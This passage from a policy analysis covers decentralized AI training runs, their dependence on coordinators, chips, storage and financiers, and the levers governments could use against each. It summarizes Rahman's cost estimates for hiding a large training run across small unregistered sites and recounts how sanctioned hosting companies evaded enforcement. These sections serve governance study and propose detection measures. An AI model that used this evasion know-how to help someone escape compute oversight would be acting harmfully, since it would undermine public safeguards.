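Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on 2 trillion tokens. Covenant-72B did better on two of seven standard tests, including a broad test of knowledge (67.1 percent against 65.6), and worse on the other five, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. They acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models were trained on different text. Roughly matching LLaMA-2-70B with half as much text is an achievement for a run over the internet, but Covenant-72B is still far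 behind the leading models of 2026.

The run depended on several outside services. Each peer uploaded its changes to its own account with Cloudflare, an American internet company, and shared access so that the others could download them. Peers were paid through Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards AI-related work in a cryptocurrency called TAO. The run also needed enough peers to stay, but having fewer than planned delayed the model rather than stopping it. The team extended training by 13,500 steps, or about a week at 21 minutes a round.

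### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis Research, a startup, used Agora to train Pluralis-8B between May 14 and June 23, 2026. The model has 8.6 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens. To show that the method doesn't need the best chips, Pluralis admitted only consumer and workstation graphics cards and one modest type of data-center card, the L40S. Over the 40 days, 176 operators contributed 330 machines, with about 60 connected at once. For each unit of computing power, the run processed 63 percent as much text as an ordinary cluster of Nvidia H100 chips. The model's error stayed slightly above that of a comparison run on a conventional cluster, but the comparison covered only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps.

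Probably few of these contributors were using gaming computers at home. Half of the machines had at least 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, many times what a gaming computer has, and 22 percent used the L40S. Many contributors were probably renting servers, so a government that wanted their names could ask the rental companies.

Pluralis could have assembled the whole model at any time, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights. It ran every computer for the first and last slices, four computers in each middle slice, and the storage from which new contributors downloaded their slice. The claim is true of the contributors, who could hold only the five middle slices. Even if all 176 operators had worked together, they could not have assembled the model, because those slices contain only 20 of its 32 layers.

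Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power. Its computers in the first and last slices accounted for 30 percent of the total. If its 20 computers in the middle slices had the same cards, which is likely, its share was about 56 percent.

One program, the Authorizer, controlled admission. It checked each applicant's hardware, connection and software, assigned the machine to a slice and issued a signed digital credential. Contributors' computers used these credentials to recognize one another without asking the Authorizer each time. But the credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could remove anyone by not renewing theirs. A court could probably have ended the run by ordering Pluralis to stop renewing credentials, without contacting any contributors. Avraham and colleagues write that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", although they want later versions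 to work without a central organizer.

In an unplanned test around step 40,000 of the run, a large group of contributors disconnected at the same time. The model's error rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps without any intervention. Machines that stay connected but keep failing do more harm. In experiments with the smaller model, training slowed markedly when fewer than about 85 percent of the expected machines completed the averaging. Agora's software therefore disconnects any machine that fails two averaging rounds out of three.

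### The break between Covenant AI and Bittensor

Bittensor consists of about a hundred subnets, each of which pays people for a particular kind of work. Its software creates new TAO and automatically divides it among the subnets according to how much TAO investors have committed to each. Covenant AI ran three subnets, one of which, Subnet 3, trained Covenant-72B. The newsletter TAO Times estimated in *Breaking of the Covenant* that Subnet 3's total value rose from $20 million to $100 million after the model's success.

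On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026), Dare accused Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, removing its control of its community channels, retiring its subnet infrastructure without consulting it and pressuring it by selling large amounts of its cryptocurrency. Dare also called Bittensor's claim that no single entity controls it "a lie".

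Steeves did not at first answer these accusations directly. He said the dispute would lead to subnets that run without an owner and to a rule tying subnet ownership to a long-term financial commitment. The next day he denied that he could suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Some Bittensor users complained that Covenant AI had left without warning. TAO Times, which took Steeves's side, called the accusations unjustified and linked the exit to subnet currency worth 37,000 TAO, or about $11 million at the price after the announcement. The German site BTC-ECHO noted in *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's claims.

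The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bittensor divides new TAO by formula, which supports Steeves's denial that he could simply switch off a subnet's payments. But investors who withdraw their TAO from a subnet reduce its share, so a large enough holder could cut its income by selling, as Dare alleged. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, a body called the Triumvirate holds the only keys that can change Bittensor's software, and one foundation runs all the computers that record its transactions. Whoever controls the keys could also cut a subnet's income directly, by rewriting the formula. The filing doesn't settle Dare's claim that Steeves effectively controls the Triumvirate. It reports that Steeves hopes to decentralize Bittensor fully by about December 2027, which implies that it was not fully decentralized in 2026.

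Three kinds of people could reduce Covenant AI's income: large investors, the holders of the keys, and anyone whose actions lower the price of TAO. The announcement alone lowered that price by 15 percent, from $338 to $285, within two hours, which reduced the dollar value of payments to everyone Bittensor pays in TAO by the same percentage.

Losing this income did not make the model unavailable, because Covenant AI had already published Covenant-72B's weights. Dare said his team would continue decentralized training elsewhere. Like a drug dealer whose market has closed, a training team can move, but it has to find new contributors and a new way to pay them.

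### What a government could press, part by part

The table below takes apart both runs. Its last column estimates how quickly someone else could replace each part.

| Part | Who controlled it in Covenant-72B | Who controlled it in Pluralis-8B | What a government could threaten | How easily others could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Peers, with at least eight B200s each | Contributors and Pluralis | The supply and rental of servers | Hard for B200s, easy for consumer cards |
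| Coordinator | Covenant AI | Pluralis | The company's money, staff and legal position | In weeks or months for Covenant-72B; hardly at all for Pluralis-8B |
| Validator or gatekeeper | The validator's operator | Pluralis, through the Authorizer | The operator and its server | In days, if the participants agree on a new one |
| Storage | Peers, through Cloudflare accounts | Pluralis, through a cloud provider | The accounts | In days, unless the only copy is lost |
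| Income | Bittensor's investors and key holders | Pluralis's investors | The price of TAO, the key holders, future investment | Slowly |
| Contributors | At least 70 peers | 176 operators | Fines, or loss of a server or account | Easily for Pluralis-8B, less easily for Covenant-72B |

The coordinator is the best target in both runs, but removing it would have had different effects. Every peer in Covenant-72B had the full model, so any of them could have restarted the run with a new validator and a new source of pay. If a court had stopped Pluralis and sealed its computers, the contributors would have had a model without its first and last layers, and could have continued only by training new ones.

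Slicing was meant to protect contributors. Avraham and colleagues argue that if nobody can take the finished model, the people who trained it can share its value. Slicing also helps governments worried about dangerous models. Someone who wants to publish a sliced model has to get every slice, so deterring the coordinator may be enough to prevent a release. By contrast, in a run like Covenant-72B, a government would have to deter every peer that has a copy.

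Threatening contributors looks much less promising for a run like Pluralis-8B, because 612 different applicants tried to join for about 60 places. Contributors gain little from taking part, so a small penalty would probably put many of them off. But if 90 percent of the applicants had been scared away, 61 would have been left, just enough to fill the run. The real reserve was smaller, since only a few dozen applicants were active on a typical day and some had unsuitable machines. Even so, 404 of the 612 never got in, and those who did typically waited about six hours.

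Covenant-72B's peers are better targets because there were fewer of them and each needed expensive equipment. Losing half of the roughly 24 peers that submitted work in a typical round would have left about 12, fewer than the 17 whose work the run normally used. Their Cloudflare accounts may also have contained payment details that could identify them. But they earned TAO, so the penalty would have to outweigh that income.

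Chips are the only part that every design needs. Kryś and colleagues stress that the new methods let people train on scattered chips but don't reduce the number needed, so they expect export controls to stay relevant. Finding the chips is harder, because an organizer could rent a few servers from each of several cloud companies, and none of those companies would see a run large enough to report. The computers in INTELLECT-1 exchanged data only once every 38 minutes, so they produced little distinctive traffic for a provider to notice. Kryś and colleagues think cloud companies could still spot such runs if they compared records, which they mostly don't do.

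Storage is the easiest part to cut off and one of the easiest to replace. Cloudflare could have closed the peers' accounts within hours, but other companies sell nearly identical storage. Losing the storage would have hurt Pluralis-8B more than Covenant-72B, because new Pluralis-8B contributors got their slices from it. But Pluralis's own computers also held copies, so Pluralis could have set up new storage.

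Investors may be a more lasting source of pressure, because decentralized training has become a business. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that six startups in the field had raised about $145 million, including $20 million for Prime Intellect and $7.6 million for Pluralis. Prime Intellect's goal of open, collectively owned AI now depends partly on people who expect a return. An investor who fears sanctions or a lawsuit can refuse to fund the next run without any court involvement. A project staffed entirely by volunteers would not face this pressure, but it would struggle to pay for servers like those Covenant-72B used.

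Developers could remove the central parts, but Pluralis-8B shows that doing so can make training slower and less reliable. The computers on Agora found one another through a directory stored among themselves rather than on a central server, and once outside contributors joined, lookups took nine to ten times as long. Pluralis let only its own computers do the averaging, because a contributor who left halfway through could have spoiled the round for everyone holding that slice. A coordinator who expects prosecution still has a reason to accept these problems to avoid being in charge.

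## Can diffuse developers matter if frontier AI takes the resources of a state?

A coordinator who avoids prosecution still needs chips, and training a leading AI model now takes far more of them than any group of volunteers has assembled. If that stays true, governments could concentrate on the few companies that own enough chips and worry much less about projects like Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B. This argument is strong for groups that want to train a leading model from scratch, but much weaker for groups that can download a model a company has already trained.

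### What a leading model takes

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, or FLOP. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that the number of FLOP used to train leading language models has risen about fivefold every year since 2020.

Costs have also grown. Epoch's estimates, charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, put the most expensive training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023. The final run is only a small part of what a developer spends on R&D compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. Anthropic spent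 nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, more than most countries spend on their armed forces.

Electricity is another obstacle. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites a forecast that by 2030 a leading training run will need five gigawatts, enough to power New York City. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply the compute, even if they spread a run over several sites. A government could therefore watch those companies' chip purchases. Decentralized training might also increase these companies' lead over smaller developers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how one company could link many large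 sites into a ten-gigawatt run about 100 times the size of Grok 4's.

### A thousandfold gap

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (December 2025) put the largest internet runs at between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. With ordinary methods, computers on home connections would need about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The averaging and compression methods described in the previous section cut the traffic so much that Epoch expects runs of Grok 4's size to be technically feasible over the internet. It doubts that anyone can gather enough chips, so slow connections are not the main reason internet runs are smaller.

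Internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for the leading companies. The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of 20 / 5 = 4 each year, and the time to close it is

ln(1,000) / ln(4) ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch gives five and a half years, or mid-2031. The difference is probably due to rounding, since either a gap of 2,000 or growth of 17.6-fold instead of 20-fold would give Epoch's answer.

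Epoch still doubts that training runs over the internet will catch up this decade, because they grew from almost nothing and may soon run out of computers to recruit. It compares them with Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins. Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, 100 days of computing would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-4 but a twenty-fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

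Bitcoin is a more hopeful comparison for decentralized AI, because its miners earn money. They own about $30 billion of equipment, and an AI data center that cost as much could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the compute used to train Grok 4. But Bitcoin's specialized machines can't train AI models, so a decentralized AI project would have to persuade people to spend another $30 billion on AI hardware.

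Epoch concludes from these cases that internet runs could grow by another 50 to 5,000 times, and that the present pace could last three to six years. Three to six years looks too long, because at 20-fold a year a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Epoch's range is right only if internet runs grow 4-fold a year, which is the rate at which the gap closes. If growth stopped after 2.8 years, internet runs would still be about 20 times smaller than the leading ones and the gap would then widen again, which makes the case against parity this decade stronger than Epoch suggests.

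Model quality would also suffer. Epoch extrapolates from published experiments that a training run spread over 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a run in a single data center to produce an equally good model.

### The runs of 2026

Weight counts make some of this year's training runs look bigger than they were. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a model with 100 billion weights that the company Macrocosmos trained on 48 chips in five American data centers. Cruz calls it the largest such run over the open internet, but his team stopped it after about two days to save money, when it had processed only 1.1 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. He presents it as a test of the method, not a finished model.

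Marin, an open research project, falls between a company and a collective. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), a foundation set up by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and his wife Lori donated the compute. The model has 535 billion weights but uses only 23 billion of them on any one token. The main stage of training should end on December 1.

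A common formula allows a rough comparison:

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights in use × tokens

| Run | Weights in use | Tokens | FLOP | Times smaller than Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 |
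| Marin (unfinished) | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 200 |

Covenant-72B was still about 1,000 times smaller than Grok 4, which was by then eight months old. If the leading companies had kept growing fivefold a year, the gap in March 2026 was nearer 3,000 times. Covenant-72B was eight times the size of INTELLECT-1, released about 16 months earlier, so growth between the two was also roughly fivefold a year, no faster than at the leading companies. Two runs are weak evidence against a trend that goes back to 2020, but nothing in them suggests that the gap is closing.

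Money seems to limit these projects more than technology does. Cruz puts the rent for one of Covenant-72B's peers, a server with eight B200 chips, at about $50 an hour. Training must have taken about 80 days at the run's reported speed, so renting 24 peers would have cost about $2.3 million. The Huangs' single gift is paying for a run about five times as large.

Supporters expect much more. The cryptocurrency investor Jake Brukhman, writing in Fair Observer (*You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, 2026), compares data centers to the mainframes that lost out to personal computers. He cites Epoch's growth rates as evidence that the gap is closing but leaves out Epoch's doubts about whether that growth can last. He also writes that Pluralis used thousands of graphics cards, whereas Avraham and colleagues counted 330 contributed machines.

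A new project called Teutonic took over the Bittensor subnet that Covenant AI had left. TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* quotes Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves, known as "Const", promising a model with a trillion weights. The model Teutonic has released has 10 billion weights, according to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*.

### The same ability for less money

A group can do harm without a leading model if the abilities of older models are harmful enough, and training a model with those abilities gets cheaper every year. One widely used estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed to train a model of a given quality to a third each year. The computing a dollar buys also grows by a factor of about 1.37 each year. Together, these trends cut the training cost by a factor of about 4.1 (3 × 1.37) each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about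 $24 million next year and $1.4 million in three years.

Other estimates are higher, but they measure different things. Epoch AI finds that the price of using a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the ability. That helps a group that wants to run a model more than one that wants to train it. The policy writer Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that, 18 months after GPT-4 appeared, models with 8 billion weights matched it on important tests, though GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion. But a small model isn't necessarily cheap to train, because developers often train small models on far more text.

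These savings don't reach everyone equally. Covenant-72B roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had released 32 months earlier. If the compute needed had fallen to a third each year, Covenant AI could have used about 19 times less than Meta. By the formula above, it used only 1.75 times less. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the internet run lost much of the benefit of newer methods. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark similarly writes in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449* (2026), that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but seems a little old-fashioned now.

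### Starting from a published model

A group that downloads an open-weight model can skip most of this work. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with its earlier estimate of three. The gap on its capability index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't practice on. It concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although open models may score too low on the private tests if the companies hosting the models run them badly. For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a lag of six to seven months.

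Even a lag of eight months is short beside that of a model trained over the internet. If leading companies use five times as much compute each year and get three times as much out of it, their effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A group with 1,000 times less compute and equally good methods would then be

ln(1,000) / ln(15) ≈ 2.6 years

behind, and Covenant-72B did somewhat worse than that.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 project has already used more than 800 computers, connected over the internet, to improve the reasoning of QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The project used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is rewarded for its better answers. This method suits scattered computers because most of the work is generating the attempts, which each computer can do alone. Transformer warns that monitoring could become harder if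 more of a model's ability comes from this kind of training.

Some people also think danger begins well below the leading models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Covenant-72B used nearly five times the lower amount. It was trained on ordinary text, so the biological threshold would not have applied, but it shows that a collective can already complete a run large enough to have required reporting if the data had been biological. The threshold was only a judgment about where danger might start, and nobody has shown that a biological model of this size would help a terrorist.

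Ball adds that any fixed limit becomes outdated. A government that leaves it unchanged will regulate more and more small developers as compute gets cheaper. If it raises the limit, it will miss small models that can do what large ones could a few years earlier. He wrote this in 2024, and events since then mostly support him.

When a dangerous ability first appears in a company's closed model, the lag probably gives governments several months to prepare defenses before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. They can use that time only if the company tells them what its model can do.

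### Could a rich actor hide a large run?

A wealthy company or a government might split a large training run across small sites to escape regulation, even though it could afford a data center. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) built a simulator to estimate what this would cost. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, and he partly aimed to find gaps in MIRI's proposed treaty. His figures cover only the hardware, in sites too small to need registration under any existing or proposed rule.

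| Limit | What the rule does above it | Rahman's hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, in MIRI's proposed treaty | Bans the training run | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, in the EU's AI Act | Requires safety tests | $31 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, in California's SB 53 | Requires safety disclosures and incident reports | $3.8 billion |

Going from the European limit to the Californian one takes ten times the compute but more than 120 times the money, because scattered computers work together less efficiently as their number grows. The resulting model would also be worse than one trained with the same compute in an efficient data center. Rahman estimates that $3.8 billion of scattered hardware would produce a model about as good as one such a data center could train with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute Epoch estimates was used to train GPT-4.

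Nobody has much reason to evade the existing laws this way. SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million, so a company would spend billions to avoid a fine it could easily pay. Rahman agrees that the extra cost makes no business sense today. His results matter most for a future law or treaty that bans large training runs outright.

He also acknowledges that his efficiency estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments behind them, which used models with at most 16 billion weights and at most 16 copies training in parallel. His largest cases involve models up to 300 times that size and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B did better than he had first assumed, which suggests that he was too pessimistic about compression. But he assumes that the evader has enough good text and that no computer falls behind the others, both of which favor the evader. He considers the estimates above 10²⁶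 FLOP the least certain.

The most generous assumption is probably time. A run can last too long, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and a bigger budget will overtake it. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of chip performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates they are ln(1.37) = 0.31, ln(3) = 1.10 and ln(3.5) = 1.25, so T is about 0.375 years, or four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty has slowed all three, which raises T to 740 days. His prices depend on this assumption, because finishing in four and a half months would take more than five times as much hardware. He writes that a six-month run would still exceed the limits by a wide margin, but the cheapest set-ups behind his headline prices barely exceed them in two years.

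### How inspectors could find it

Rahman rates six countermeasures and recommends four. He rejects limits on internet speed, which would burden everyone, and monitoring of internet traffic, which he expects to fail.

| Measure | What it does | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | Records who owns each AI chip and roughly where it is | High | Medium |
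| Whistleblower program | Pays and protects insiders who report a secret run | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Makes owners register sites with a lot of fast memory | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Lets inspectors visit suspicious sites | Medium | Medium |

A chip registry is especially useful against scattered training runs, which use compute less efficiently and so need more chips than a run in one data center. Chips could also verify their location by answering coded messages from servers at known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay would show the farthest the chip could be from each server. But chips already in use lack this feature, and most can't get it through an update.

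Ansari (2026) reviews 20 such ideas in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. Chips that securely count their own operations, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Cloud companies' billing records are usable now, but they don't cover privately owned chips.

A registry would also have to cope with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled AI chips, about 100 times what Rahman's run at the European limit would cost. The gap shows that illegal trade on this scale shows up in public statistics.

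The memory limit is Rahman's addition to the treaty. The original draft required registration only for sites with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Older chips can offer much more memory for the same computing power, so each site can hold a larger model. Rahman would also require registration above 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s. In his paper, he estimates that this would force an evader to run about five times as many sites for equal quality and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP model by about half. In his earlier summary, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), he wrote that the cost would nearly double.

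Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for inspections. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. Finding one site of a training run spread across several might reveal the others, because the sites have to exchange data. But it would help inspectors to visit several suspected sites at once, because the newest training methods can continue after losing some sites.

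### Why a bigger run is easier to find

Every additional site needs equipment, rent, repairs and people who know about it. If each of n people has an independent chance r of reporting the run, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is only 0.5 percent, the chance of a report is 5 percent with ten people, 39 percent with 100 and more than 99 percent with 1,000. This is p, the chance of punishment in the first section's rule, so p rises with the size of the run even if the police do nothing new. Rewards for informants raise p further by raising r. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports.

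The formula overstates the danger to an evader whose staff don't know what they are working on. Most of the workers at SCOPE, the Malaysian company in the Khan network, apparently thought they were making parts for the oil industry. Technicians who install servers might likewise believe they are working for an ordinary business. Rahman gives whistleblower programs a low rating against states because one country's program can't easily reach insiders who work for a foreign government.

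A public collective doesn't need to hide, but it has to advertise for contributors. The larger it tries to become, the more easily a government can find its organizers and order them to stop before the training run reaches a dangerous size. Both secret and public projects become easier to find as they grow, but a small group that adapts a published model on a few rented servers avoids nearly all of this risk.

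### What needs a state, a company or neither

| Activity | What it takes now | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new leading model | Hundreds of millions of dollars for the final run, billions a year for research | A very large company, or a state that can get the chips |
| Publish a model a few months behind the leaders | Probably much less, since others have already found out what works | A company |
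| Hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP for two years | At least $3.8 billion of hardware and a loyal staff | Realistically, only a state |
| Hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP for two years | At least $31 million of hardware | A company or a rich person, unless chips are registered |
| Train a model like the better open ones of 2023 | About $2 million | A paid collective |
| Adapt a published model | A small part of the cost of training it | A small group |

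Only actors that governments can threaten in the usual ways can therefore still train a leading model. Diffuse groups matter mainly because of the models they can download, and those come from a handful of companies, many of them Chinese, that choose to publish their weights. If these companies stopped, diffuse groups could keep the models they already had but would fall further behind each month. Brukhman notes that Alibaba has kept its last three models closed, and hopes that decentralized training will fill the gap. On the evidence of 2026, models trained this way would be about three years behind the leaders.

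## Which suppliers and financiers of diffuse AI developers can be threatened?

A small group that adapts a published model may own almost nothing that a government can threaten, but it needs others to rent it servers, host its files and move its money. These suppliers and financiers usually have offices, licenses and bank accounts, and they seldom care much about any one customer.

The first section's rule implies that even a small chance of a large fine can deter suppliers and financiers. Suppose a cloud company earns $100 from renting out a server and faces a $5 million fine if it serves a forbidden customer. It should turn a customer away once it sees more than a one in 50,000 chance of the fine. This holds even if the customer is a fanatic who would run any risk, because the company weighs only its own profit against its own fine.

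### Terrorist financing and secondary sanctions

A 1996 American law makes it a crime to give a foreign terrorist organization "material support", which covers money, equipment, training and most services. A supplier is guilty if it knows that the government has put the group on its terrorism list or that the group commits terrorism, even if the supplier doesn't want an attack. In 2022 the French cement company Lafarge pleaded guilty to conspiring to support Islamic State and another armed group in Syria, which it had paid about $6 million to keep a plant running. Although no court could have collected a fine from Islamic State, Lafarge agreed to pay the United States $778 million.

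Secondary sanctions go further than ordinary ones because they threaten foreigners who deal with the target, even if those foreigners break no law at home. The threat is usually loss of access to dollars. In December 2023 President Biden authorized secondary sanctions against foreign banks that handled significant payments for Russia's arms industry. Within months, large Chinese and Turkish banks were delaying or refusing Russian payments, some of them for ordinary goods. So the threat worked best on banks that needed dollars, while smaller banks with little dollar business took over part of the trade, as did middlemen who charged a commission.

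### Hosting companies that served criminals

Bulletproof hosting companies rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints about them. Western governments have sanctioned several since February 2025.

| Company | Sanctions | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Zservers | US, UK and Australia, February 2025 | Dutch police seized 127 servers in Amsterdam that week |
| Stark Industries | EU, May 2025 | The business moved to new companies; Dutch police arrested two men a year later |
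| Aeza | US, July 2025 | Its internet addresses began moving to a front company within three weeks |
| Media Land | US, UK and Australia, November 2025 | The network stayed active; a Moscow court put its owner under house arrest by April 2026 |

Zservers rented servers to LockBit's affiliates, according to The Record's *Russian bulletproof hosting service Zservers sanctioned by US for LockBit coordination*. It already had financiers who were as unconcerned about sanctions as it was. ForkLog reports that it cashed out through Garantex, a Russian exchange already under US sanctions, and through trading services that did not check identities.

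Press reports gave Stark's owners about 12 days' warning of the sanctions, and they moved many of their IP addresses to a new company in Moldova, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025). Recorded Future (2025) found that the business changed its name and transferred assets to a Dutch company nine days after the sanctions. Silent Push, which tracks criminal servers, saw Aeza's addresses moving to a front company called Hypercore on July 20, 2025. The United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore that November.

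Media Land is the clearest example of how sanctions affected a host's customers. Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* found fake delivery sites and mass scanning for vulnerable machines on its network two months after the sanctions. Team Cymru sells network monitoring, so it has an interest in reporting such activity, but a second company's data support its finding. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) followed 2,240 websites that used a service run by Media Land's owner, Aleksandr Volosovik. The service faltered in late April 2026, when he was facing charges in Russia over payment fraud. By June, 1,156 of the sites (52 percent) were still on his servers, 283 had moved and 801 had gone offline. Fraudulent websites rarely last long, so many of the 801 might have vanished anyway. One of his former resellers soon opened a similar service at $80 per website.

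Customers paid these companies to ignore legal threats, so further threats did little to change them. Threats were more effective in the Netherlands against people who dealt with a sanctioned company, because they had property and lived within reach of the police. In May 2026 Dutch investigators arrested the co-owners of two companies that had taken over Stark's equipment, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Willkie's *Dutch authorities arrest two men suspected of violating Russia sanctions* (2026) explains that the men are suspected of making economic resources available to sanctioned entities, a crime under a 1977 law. Intel 471 expects lasting results only if police also put pressure on the networks, domain registrars and payment services that support a criminal host.

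AI developers start out with suppliers that respond to pressure, such as Cloudflare. A project that lost them would have to use hosts like Media Land, which probably own few of the chips that training needs.

### Chip sellers and clouds

Under American export law, anyone who willfully ships a controlled chip abroad without a license risks up to 20 years in prison. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in a smuggling case that involved at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The case shows that sellers risk severe punishment, but the timing of its announcement made the threat less clear. The Justice Department announced it in December, on the same day that President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers.

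Renting a chip used to be much easier than buying one. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large, potentially dangerous models. The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office a year later.

A narrower rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the center will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a center that already has its chips and was already serving such customers has 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The threat works because data centers need new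 chips every few years, and most of the best chips depend on American technology.

The rule also makes it hard for exporters to plead ignorance. They must keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, and if the center won't provide enough information, they must resolve the problem before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Commerce may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, a threat much like those governments have made against states that host terrorists.

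Diffuse developers would mostly escape this rule because it depends on where a company has its headquarters, and a volunteer collective may have none. The limit is also high, at the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In under three weeks, that many H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could complete as many operations as Covenant-72B's whole training run.

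Congress is considering further duties for sellers under the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted. According to the March 2026 text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department could choose among methods such as location checks and periodic audits, and would have up to a year to impose them. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense package. The package still had to pass. Even if enacted, the bill would cover only exported chips, so it would not help to find contributors inside the United States.

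### Model hubs

American law imposes few duties on model hubs. A hub must respond to copyright complaints if it wants protection from lawsuits, and since May 2026 platforms have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images posted without consent. Neither duty applies to a model merely because it is dangerous.

Hubs do remove models under their own rules. In June 2022, without a court order, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a forum notorious for racism.

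A government might soon have more leverage over Hugging Face. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying the company for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. Nvidia needs export licenses, and senators are already questioning its compliance, so a request to remove a model would carry more weight with Nvidia than with an independent startup. But Nvidia also sells chips to people who run open models, which gives it a reason to resist a broad ban on them.

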